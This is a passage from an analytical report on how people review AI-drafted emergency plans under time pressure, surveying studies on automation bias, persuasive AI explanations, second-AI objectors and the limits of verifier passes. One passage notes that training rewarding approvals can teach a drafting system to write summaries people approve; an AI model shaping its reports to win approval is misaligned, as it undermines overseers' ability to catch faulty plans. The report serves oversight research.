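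Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the machine. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst of all when the machine did more than they expected. The filter rule in the grid example has this kind of fault, because it also blocks the factory signal.

Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automated systems and the difficulty of predicting what those systems will do. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved away from scanning all their instruments and instead check particular ones for the effects they expect. This helps them notice when an expected effect is missing, but it is much less useful for noticing an extra one, because a pilot who doesn't expect a side effect has no reason to look at the instrument that would show it. Someone approving a novel countermeasure has few expectations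 to check.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, but so did pilots with low trust in the automated systems. Telling approvers to be suspicious of the AI drafter may therefore do little good. Pilots who distrust a machine may also know less about how it behaves, but a correlation can't establish that.

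Missing a fault also makes recovery slower. Olson reports a 1999 simulator study in which one system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some started troubleshooting an autopilot that was working correctly. If the factories shut down ten minutes after the filter starts, the night operator might likewise blame the malware and tighten the filter.

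Because every descent contained a conflict, the experiment measured how often pilots missed bad proposals but not how often they would have rejected good ones. It also did not separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the faulty proposal.

### Separating time pressure from wrong advice

An experiment can separate the two by testing people with and without a time limit, and with and without a machine's advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Doctors need the estimate because genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA.

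Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an estimate from a real AI program. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level one common test requires.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
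|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI program's estimate | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure alone added less than two points to the average error. Participants abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in about 7% of judgements, with or without the countdown. They relied slightly more on the program when rushed. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The extra reliance was reasonable on the whole, because rushed participants with the program still made smaller errors than unhurried participants without it.

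When the advice misled them, the average error was about eight points larger under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the program was right, so when the program was wrong, it overturned a right answer more than 7% of the time. But some people would have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and the experiment had no group that judged the images twice without help. Correct advice also fixed 29 wrong answers, while wrong advice spoiled 38 right ones. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), a shorter report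 on the experiment, adds that participants had no clinical background on the patients and might have taken less care than they do at work.

More experienced participants relied on the program less. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an approver's confidence in a machine-drafted plan is poor evidence that they have checked it.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people under time pressure relied more on an automated aid and another in which they relied on it less. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. A pathologist has all the evidence in one picture and routinely makes quick estimates from it. Olson and Sarter's pilots had to work out what the aircraft would do and find the right display to check it, and a time limit can cut that kind of search short. The night operator's job is much closer to the pilots', since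 the factory signal isn't on the summary page and the operator would have to look for it.

Work with current AI agents supports the same conclusion. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), experts and novices used AI agents to produce a notebook from a written brief. The more of the work people did themselves, the less of the notebook they finished (correlation −0.59). Handing work to the agent got more of it done but left people with a weaker understanding of the result. Even experts could miss subtle errors that needed careful checking, including in parts of the test that involved no agent. Some of the missed errors must therefore come from the difficulty of checking rather than the agent's influence, and better warnings about trusting AI would not prevent those.

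### Six thousand options in an hour

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of exercises called DASH, in which software companies built planning tools and tried them with military staff in Las Vegas. The second, in July, was about choosing a weapon system to destroy a given target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account by Henley, reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

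That is about 300 options per problem. If the problems came one after another, each would have taken three minutes, or 0.6 seconds per option. At one minute per option, a reviewer would need five hours for a single problem and 100 hours for the whole set.

Henley describes the tools' accuracy as on par with human performance. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him telling reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But not all of the software's plans would have worked, and the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather. Such a plan can look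 normal to someone who doesn't think about the weather. Claude attributed the errors to the companies having only two weeks to write their software, and expected later versions to take such factors into account. He also expected that people would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

Nobody has to read all 300 options, because one good plan is enough, but a person or the software must pick the few that the approver sees. If the software picks them, its ranking is more advice that the approver has no time to check. The share of valid options in the whole set also matters. Henley mentions one case in which 70% of recommendations were valid and a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. If an approver gets three options picked at random from a set that is 70% valid, all three will be valid only about a third of the time.

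Having many options doesn't protect against a fault they all share. If the software ignores cloud cover, every option that uses an infrared weapon will have the same error, and an approver won't discover it by comparing ten of them. Three options from three separately built tools might be more useful than 300 from one, although separately built tools can also share mistakes, as the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

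The number of options also affects how thoroughly anyone can check each one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model check drafts containing planted errors while limiting how many lines it could look up in company accounts. The model caught none of the bad drafts with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test didn't include human reviewers, but if their catch rate rises with effort in a roughly similar way, an approver with time for nine checks would do far better to use them all on one plan than to check nine plans once each.

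### Did the machines plan better than the people?

In the third exercise, in September 2025, the tools had to draft whole courses of action for American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

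The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said the organisers deliberately went beyond the operators' normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, and people often forgot or misremembered their contents. By contrast, the company behind the 97% result had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in making a plan that people can carry out.

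These conditions make the exercise a poor test of how well military staff normally plan, but more relevant to novel countermeasures, since an emergency also puts people under stress and outside their training. However, the 97% came from the best of several tools, and an organisation choosing one before an emergency can't be sure of getting the best. Henley also notes that the simulation did not fully model the weather, and people added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. The exercise may therefore have been a weak test for errors like the infrared weapon in cloud.

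Breaking Defense attributes the viability judgments to the Air Force, but neither it nor Henley reports who the judges were, how long they took or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The 97% may be a good measure of the plans if the judges had hours and a full set of data, but an approver with a few minutes couldn't repeat that check. If the judges took only a few minutes, they could have missed subtle errors, and the true share of viable plans would then be lower.

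Taken at face value, the figures weigh against letting people replace the machine's plans with their own. Suppose the strong reviewer from the earlier arithmetic, with a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 10%, replaces every rejected plan with a human one. If 97% of the machine's plans and 48% of the human ones are viable, the share of viable plans falls from 97% to about 93%. Replacing plans this way lowers the share unless the catch rate is at least 35 times the false rejection rate. If the reviewer asks the machine for another plan instead, and the faults in the two plans are unrelated, the share rises to about 98.5%. That improvement disappears if the second plan has the same fault as the first.

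This arithmetic treats every non-viable plan as equally bad, although some may waste fuel and others may lose an aircraft. It also takes the approver's abilities from an invented example, because the published results cover how well people and machines write plans but not how well the operators judged the machines' plans. Judging a plan is a different skill from writing one. Someone who would never have come up with a good plan may still see at once that an infrared weapon is no use in cloud. But an approver may also lack knowledge needed for both tasks, as the airman with no background in electronic warfare probably did.

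The operators' own comments don't settle it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more as she used them. She described some of their outputs as about 80% solutions and a good foundation to build on. That sounds more like editing than approving. Editing can repair a flawed plan, but it takes time and may introduce faults that nobody has tested for. Her growing trust may have been well founded or the start of complacency. Deliberately adding faults to the tools' outputs could have shown which. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used this method for less dangerous work. It planted plausible faults, such as a missing essential step, in some AI-written plans for writing tasks.

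## Experiments on how the plan is presented

An approver judges a plan from what the screen shows, so the screen's design may change how many bad plans are approved. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two displays on 27 pilots, who flew 20 simulated landing approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no computer aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's state, and nine had a display that showed them what to do.

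Both displays helped pilots when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The harm was particularly large with the display that gave commands, and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a display of the aircraft's state may be the better choice unless designers can count on the aid being perfectly reliable.

A likely reason is that a statement about the aircraft is easier to check than an order. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail can compare this with how the aircraft is handling, but one who reads only "reduce power" has to guess the diagnosis behind the order. In unfamiliar conditions, the pilot also has no memory of how the aircraft should behave. A novel countermeasure has both disadvantages, because it is an instruction and is unfamiliar by definition.

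The night operator, though, needs a plan as well as enough information about the grid to check it. Pilots can fly the aircraft themselves once they know where the ice is, but an operator who knows only which controllers are infected would have to invent a filter rule and an isolation plan in eight minutes.

### One plan, several plans, or changes to a familiar one

A single recommended plan takes the least time to read but is the closest to a command. Checking that it works doesn't tell the approver whether a better plan exists. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) included this problem in logic puzzles where people chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI system sometimes recommended a medicine that worked but wasn't the best one. The researchers expected people to accept this advice more readily than plainly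 wrong advice, because it passes a quick check.

A list of options at least lets operators see that there are alternatives. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a power-grid control room, which offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines. GridOptions works up to 24 hours ahead, so operators can often take their time, but the night operator would have two minutes and forty seconds for each of three plans. If the list is ranked, operators may also treat the top plan much like a single recommendation.

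There is little evidence on whether ranked lists help people reject bad plans under a time limit. If the screen has room for only one alternative, the best choice is probably a smaller version of the same plan, such as the filter without the isolation, because the operator has already read most of it.

The screen could also draw the operator's attention to the unfamiliar parts of the draft by showing how it differs from a playbook they have practised. In the grid example, it would show that the filter rule is new and that the isolation plan uses local settings where the playbook calls for manual operation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of people checking the work of a web-browsing AI agent, three of the first twelve participants asked to see more clearly what had changed when the agent revised its plan. Similarly,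 *A Conceptual Framework* suggests alerting grid operators when a tool recommends an action it has never recommended before.

Neither source tested whether showing the differences helps people find faults. Showing them could also hide some faults, because a step that is safe in the playbook may be dangerous when combined with a new one.

### Explanations

Early experiments found little benefit in explaining an AI system's advice. Alufaisan and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw an explanation of a program's prediction were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that such explanations often bring no improvement. Most of the explanations listed the rules or features behind a prediction, whereas a language model can write its explanation as a fluent paragraph.

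*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such paragraphs do better. Each of 320 people judged 20 cases, deciding either whether an adult earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older language model that was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

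Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People with neutral explanations followed the prediction more often than people without explanations. An exploratory analysis suggests that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. The same effect in an approver would lower both the false rejection rate and the catch rate.

Extremely persuasive explanations also made people take longer to answer, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen. There was no deadline, so the experiment can't show what happens when people run out of time to think. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. A line about uncertainty may therefore help the night operator more than a paragraph of reasons.

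### Listing what the plan assumes

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI system and its reliability. A list of requirements and assumptions belongs mainly to the first group, because it gives the approver specific things to check.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched twelve people use the agent for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. This case resembles the factory signal in the grid example, because the answer looks complete but depends on something nobody has checked.

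The researchers then gave twelve people finished answers in three formats: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to supporting screenshots, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions.

| | Flowchart | Text with links | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers that people accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
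| Average time on a wrong answer | 7 min 7 s | 4 min 54 s | 9 min 2 s |
| Average time on a right answer | 5 min 20 s | 9 min 34 s | 8 min 12 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. The flowchart made this mistake more likely because it showed a sensible series of steps without showing whether the agent had carried out each one properly. People were most accurate with the list of requirements and assumptions, but reviewing a wrong answer with it took longer than the night operator's approval window. The times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, so a silent reader would be faster. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from only about 23 judgements. Each format also had its own tasks, which may account for some of the differences.

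In a third study, with twelve participants, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A tidy list may reassure people just as a sensible-looking flowchart does.

A list also can't include an assumption the drafter hasn't identified. The drafter might still report that it found no other use of the message type in the last 90 days of network traffic. That statement would be true but would miss a factory signal that appears perhaps twice a year. An operator who sees the 90-day figure might at least notice the gap.

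### Making the approver think first

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing*, designing the screen so that people must think about a decision before they can accept an AI system's advice. One version asks for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

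Swaroop and colleagues tested this version with and without time pressure. In their second experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to solve as many of the alien puzzles as they could. Some had a timer showing a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI's advice was wrong or suboptimal in about 40% of cases.

| | No timer: advice first | No timer: own answer first | Timer: advice first | Timer: own answer first |
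|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad advice that people followed | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| Average time per puzzle | 76 s | 79 s | 41 s | 55 s |
| Average score (out of 1) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

With the timer, people who saw the advice before answering followed bad advice considerably more often than people who answered first. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, about a third more time. The order made no clear difference when there was no timer.

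The scores barely differed, so people who avoided bad advice either gave a poor answer of their own or also turned down some good advice. In the grid example, avoiding bad advice would help more than in the puzzles, because rejecting a harmful plan prevents its damage even if the operator has no better plan. But rejecting a good plan lets the malware keep spreading.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found a reason not to make people work alone for too long. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision, using seven documents, some of them unreliable. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of their time, and some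 not at all.

When participants had ten minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better-argued essays. The average score was 3.80 for those who had it only for the first third of the time and 2.75 for those who never had it. When participants had thirty minutes, those who began alone tended to do better, and those who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. The researchers found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document in their tests, so the experiment mostly measured the benefit of good help and provides little evidence about protection against bad advice.

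The machine also influences people who have already given a first answer. The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study first judged each image without help, yet they gave the program's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied on the AI system less when they had less time to revise a first answer. An operator who spends too long on a first answer might therefore reject a good plan because there isn't enough time left to read it.

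Together, these results favour asking the operator for a brief first judgement rather than a full attempt at the problem. The operator could spend thirty seconds deciding what seems to be happening and what kind of response would suit it. Such a brief judgement is untested, and it might protect people less than giving full answers did in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles.

Another kind of cognitive forcing is to question people after they have seen the plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, three of which had planted faults. One group had to identify what a step assumed, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

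The assumptions group missed fewer faults than the what-if group but did not do significantly better than the group that answered no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's judgements were less accurate than those of the group without questions. The results give little reason to use any of the night operator's eight minutes on either question.

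### An objection from a second AI system

A second AI system could read the plan and state the most serious problem it finds. People often miss faults because the steps look reasonable, and an objection gives them something specific to check. If the objection is that 90 days of traffic might not include rare signals, the operator can call somebody who knows the equipment. Reading the objection takes a few seconds, but checking it could take most of the approval window.

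The evidence for this format is thin. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured whether agreement among several AI systems put people under pressure to conform as they made 50 decisions with AI support. The same risk applies here, because "no objection" from the second system could reassure the operator much as "passed" does. The two systems may also miss the same problems.

If the second system has to object to every plan, most of its objections to good plans will be weak, and operators will learn to skip them. It would be better to leave its space on the screen empty when it has no specific objection.

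### Who should write the summary

A drafter that describes its own plan can persuade the approver as well as inform them, even without intending to. As Mitchell and colleagues warned, training that rewards approvals can teach a system to write summaries that people approve.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and humans, including world-champion debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people. People rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. Even after the debaters had trained against the AI that had beaten them, the AI systems moved opinions about four points further than the debaters did.

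Most of this advantage seems to come from giving more information. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters had originally written 54 words in about a minute and a half. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners also rarely noticed falsehoods, and whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

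When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it went from being more persuasive than the trained debaters to about as persuasive. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much a word limit alone would reduce the AI's advantage.

These results apply only partly to the night operator. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade people, and the questions were about policies on which reasonable people disagree. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, while the operator reads half a page about a plan that will either work or fail. Operators also know far more about power grids than most survey volunteers know about policy.

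Other features of the emergency make persuasion more worrying. The AI systems' advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and no one will know much about a plan written a minute earlier. Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months, but the operator decides within minutes, before any effect has time to fade. A long list of true but unimportant claims could also use up the time the operator needs to check the important one.

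As a simple precaution, a program without a language model could fill in as much of the summary as possible from the plan's actual commands and the utility's records. The drafter would write only the parts that need judgement, within a strict word limit. Even a checklist can repeat a drafter's mistakes. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test of three formats, a requirement got a tick if the agent's own record listed it as met, even when it wasn't.

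### A one-screen brief for the night operator

The brief below applies these findings to the grid example. Its details are invented, and the screen as a whole is untested. The verifier's result would go in a separate panel.

| Line | What the operator sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Situation | Malware suspected at 6 substations. A faulty software update would also fit the logs. | Tested with pilots in icing |
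| 2. Your view (30 seconds, before the plan appears) | What would you do first? Block messages / isolate / start the playbook / can't tell | Tested only with longer first answers |
| 3. Exact actions | A: drop every type-12 message. B: disconnect these 14 substations (names listed). | Untested |
| 4. New since the playbook | A is new. B uses local settings instead of manual operation. | Untested |
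| 5. Assumptions and gaps | A assumes nothing else needs type-12 messages. Checked: last 90 days of traffic. Not checked: older traffic, equipment manuals. | Small tests, mixed results |
| 6. Undoing it | A: seconds. B: crews by road, up to 6 hours. | Untested |
| 7. Objection from a second AI system | A signal used only in power shortages might not appear in 90 days of traffic. | Untested |
| 8. Decision | A: approve or reject. B: approve or reject. Start the playbook. Can't judge. | Related experiments only |

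The first line on the screen describes the grid's state, before any instructions, because wrong information did less harm to Sarter and Schroeder's pilots when it described the situation than when it told them what to do. This description should come from the monitoring system where possible, so that the operator has a source other than the AI that drafted the plan. The line also gives another explanation that fits the logs, because the operator will first ask whether the threat is real.

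The second line asks for a quick judgement because people in a hurry followed bad advice less often when they gave their own answer first. The limit is thirty seconds because Zhi and colleagues found that starting late with AI help hurts performance when time is short. The verifier's simulation could run while the person answers, so the question might add no delay.

The third line gives the exact commands because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person who approves only a high-level plan can't catch an error in its details. "Block the malware's messages" sounds harmless, but an operator who reads "drop every type-12 message" may ask what else uses that type. The fourth line shows which parts the operator has never practised. The program that fills in the summary could write both lines without help from the drafter.

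The fifth line lists what the drafter searched and what it left out, because people who overlook an assumption may take a missing check for a clean result. This line is the drafter's best chance to expose the silent defect. It also helps with a weakness Olson and Sarter found in pilots, who often missed cases where the machine did more than they expected. Still, the line may reassure people, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final interface reassured some.

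The sixth line shows how hard it would be to reverse a wrong approval, which helps the operator decide how much evidence to ask for. The seventh line is the most speculative. The objection happens to be right in this example, but an organisation would need to measure how often its second system produces a useful objection before giving it space on the screen.

The last line separates the two actions and offers more than yes or no. Four of the first twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted another choice when the agent asked for approval. The line includes "Can't judge" because AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In one of its experiments, people who could earn money by being right were more willing to suspend judgement.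 The utility would have to decide beforehand what happens when an operator chooses "Can't judge", such as calling a second operator or holding only the steps that are hard to undo.

The brief is a little over a hundred words long and takes about half a minute to read. If the first judgement takes another thirty seconds, the operator has about seven minutes left. The operator could approve the filter immediately, then call an engineer to ask which signals the grid sends in a shortage before deciding whether to cut off fourteen substations.

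## Tests and incidents: what a verifier's pass tells the approver

The night operator's screen still has no panel for the verifier's result, which so far has been one word, "passed". How useful that result is depends on whether the verifier tested the plan, simulated it or proved something about it, and on which cases it covered.

### Tests, simulations and proofs

A test runs the actual countermeasure on chosen cases. The utility could load the filter rule onto a spare controller, play back 90 days of recorded network traffic, and look for messages that should have arrived and didn't. Anyone can repeat a failed test and see the fault, but a pass covers only the recorded traffic. Suppose the rule wrongly blocks a factory signal that comes about twice a year, at random times. The signal has roughly a 39% chance of appearing in any 90 days, so the test would miss the fault about six times in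 ten. The utility would need around eighteen months of recordings for a 95% chance of including the signal.

A simulation runs the plan on a model of the grid, so engineers can test events they would never cause on purpose, such as losing fourteen substations on the coldest night of the year. The program picks a state of the grid, applies the plan, calculates the load on every line, compares the result with the specification, and then repeats this for other states. If 400 randomly chosen states produce no failure, the utility can be 95% confident that the plan would fail in fewer than about 0.75% of such states. But that holds only if the model behaves like the grid, and only for the kinds of state the program can pick. If it never picks a state with a supply shortage, the simulation won't reveal the lost factory signal, however many times it runs.

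A proof covers every case. An engineer or an AI system describes the plan, the grid and the requirement in mathematical statements, then writes logical steps that lead from the plan and the grid to the requirement. A small program, the proof checker, confirms each step. For the filter, a proof could show that it blocks every type-12 message and lets every other message through. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes proofs as making "forall" claims and tests as making "exists" claims. Because a proof's claim is so broad, one mistake in the definitions, the model or the proof checker can invalidate it.

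A pass can mislead the operator in four ways. The specification can be wrong, like the utility's, which leaves out the factory signal. An assumption can be false, such as that the malware spreads only through type-12 messages. The range of cases can be too narrow, as with the 90 days of traffic. Or the verifier can be faulty and pass a plan that breaks a requirement it was supposed to check.

Faster computers let a verifier check a wider range of cases, and a second, separately written checker gives some protection if the first is faulty. Neither helps when a requirement is missing or an assumption is false. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions.

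### The small print on 123 verified libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published a result that shows how many qualifications a true pass can need. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse) and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. All 123 libraries could fairly be called "verified", but that word leaves out most of what a user needs to know.

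EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the main limits of these proofs. They cover only inputs under 64 MB and code reachable from the 239 entry points, about two per library, where automatic crash tests feed in data. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that its answer is right, so a library that misreads every amount in a bank statement could still pass.

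The proofs also describe programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design. Another design, x86, is much more widely used but harder to model, according to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). The same library compiles to different machine instructions for x86, so a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't apply to the x86 version. Leip's firm, Zellic, and its partner V12 published a proof about an x86 Linux program the same month, and believe it is the first to cover such a program's behaviour from start to finish.

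Working on compiled code means nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions. Keles accepts this advantage but points out that the models of the processor and of Linux still need checking. Reading the proofs is not a realistic way to check these models, because the proofs are so long. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives one figure, and Keles puts the length at a billion lines.

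Keles wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified, instead of calling software "formally verified". For each claim, they should also state what the proof establishes, what it assumes and what it leaves open. Two of the most respected verified systems, the compiler CompCert and the operating-system core seL4, had bugs despite extensive peer review.

### Programmers who knew that the checks were incomplete

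Telling people that a pass is limited may not make them check any further. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each and an AI coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them with a silent defect in the other two. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that every requirement was met. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it and question the agent.

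They resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few had simply trusted the pass, as their actions show:

| What participants did with a silent defect | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
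| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Went on to fix it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss came early, when people repeated the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without naming a risk. One task was to add up a gym member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example could not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. Similarly, the night operator could rerun the grid simulation many times and learn nothing about the factories, but a single run with a supply shortage might expose the fault.

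An approver has to recognise a bad plan but need not repair it, so the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix also count as catches. Including them gives a catch rate of 32 in 71, or 45%. The fix rate varied widely by defect, from 75% in the refund task to 8% in a timetable task, where the code merged classes that ran back to back.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This correlation doesn't prove that more time would have helped those who missed it, because fixing a defect takes time and people who already suspect a fault have a reason to keep working. The differences between tasks also count against a simple time effect, since people averaged 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where most succeeded, and 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where eleven out of twelve failed.

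Skill and recent experience seemed to matter too. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat that comparison as suggestive because the smaller group had only six people. If the pattern is real, one correct program is enough to remove the caution that a failure creates, so approvers whose drafter is usually right would seldom stay cautious for long.

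### Can people judge a specification?

A verifier can't check whether a specification is the right one, so people have to. Researchers have often assumed that people can. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that claimed humans can understand specifications written in temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

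Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, with a specification for how one team's robots could move. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some plan that met it would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" could expect to score about 50%. The specifications came as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy. (The paper reports overall accuracy but doesn't break it down by format.) Participants tended to prefer the English text. So the utility shouldn't assume that translating a specification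 into plain words is enough to let the operator judge it.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all plans. An operator who is satisfied after picturing the filter stop the malware has likewise considered only one case. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were just as confident when they were wrong.

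Earlier studies had tested only people with some training. In one, summarised by Siu and colleagues, students on a formal-methods course read specifications in a notation called Z. They were right about the symbols 89% of the time, about logical implications 79% of the time, and about operations the specification left incomplete only 63% of the time.

A larger experiment used code instead of robots. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge short AI-written rules about what a function's result must satisfy. They correctly accepted 74% of the correct rules and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, roughly 4 out of 5.

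That is a catch rate of 49% and a false rejection rate of 26%. The ratio between them is less than 2, far below the 4.75 needed in the first worked example. The programmers had no deadline but worked at something like an emergency pace, averaging 123 seconds when they spotted an incorrect rule and 97 seconds when they let one through. More experienced programmers did no better. The functions were short, and the rules came from models that are now old. A current drafter would probably make fewer mistakes, but they might not be easier to spot.

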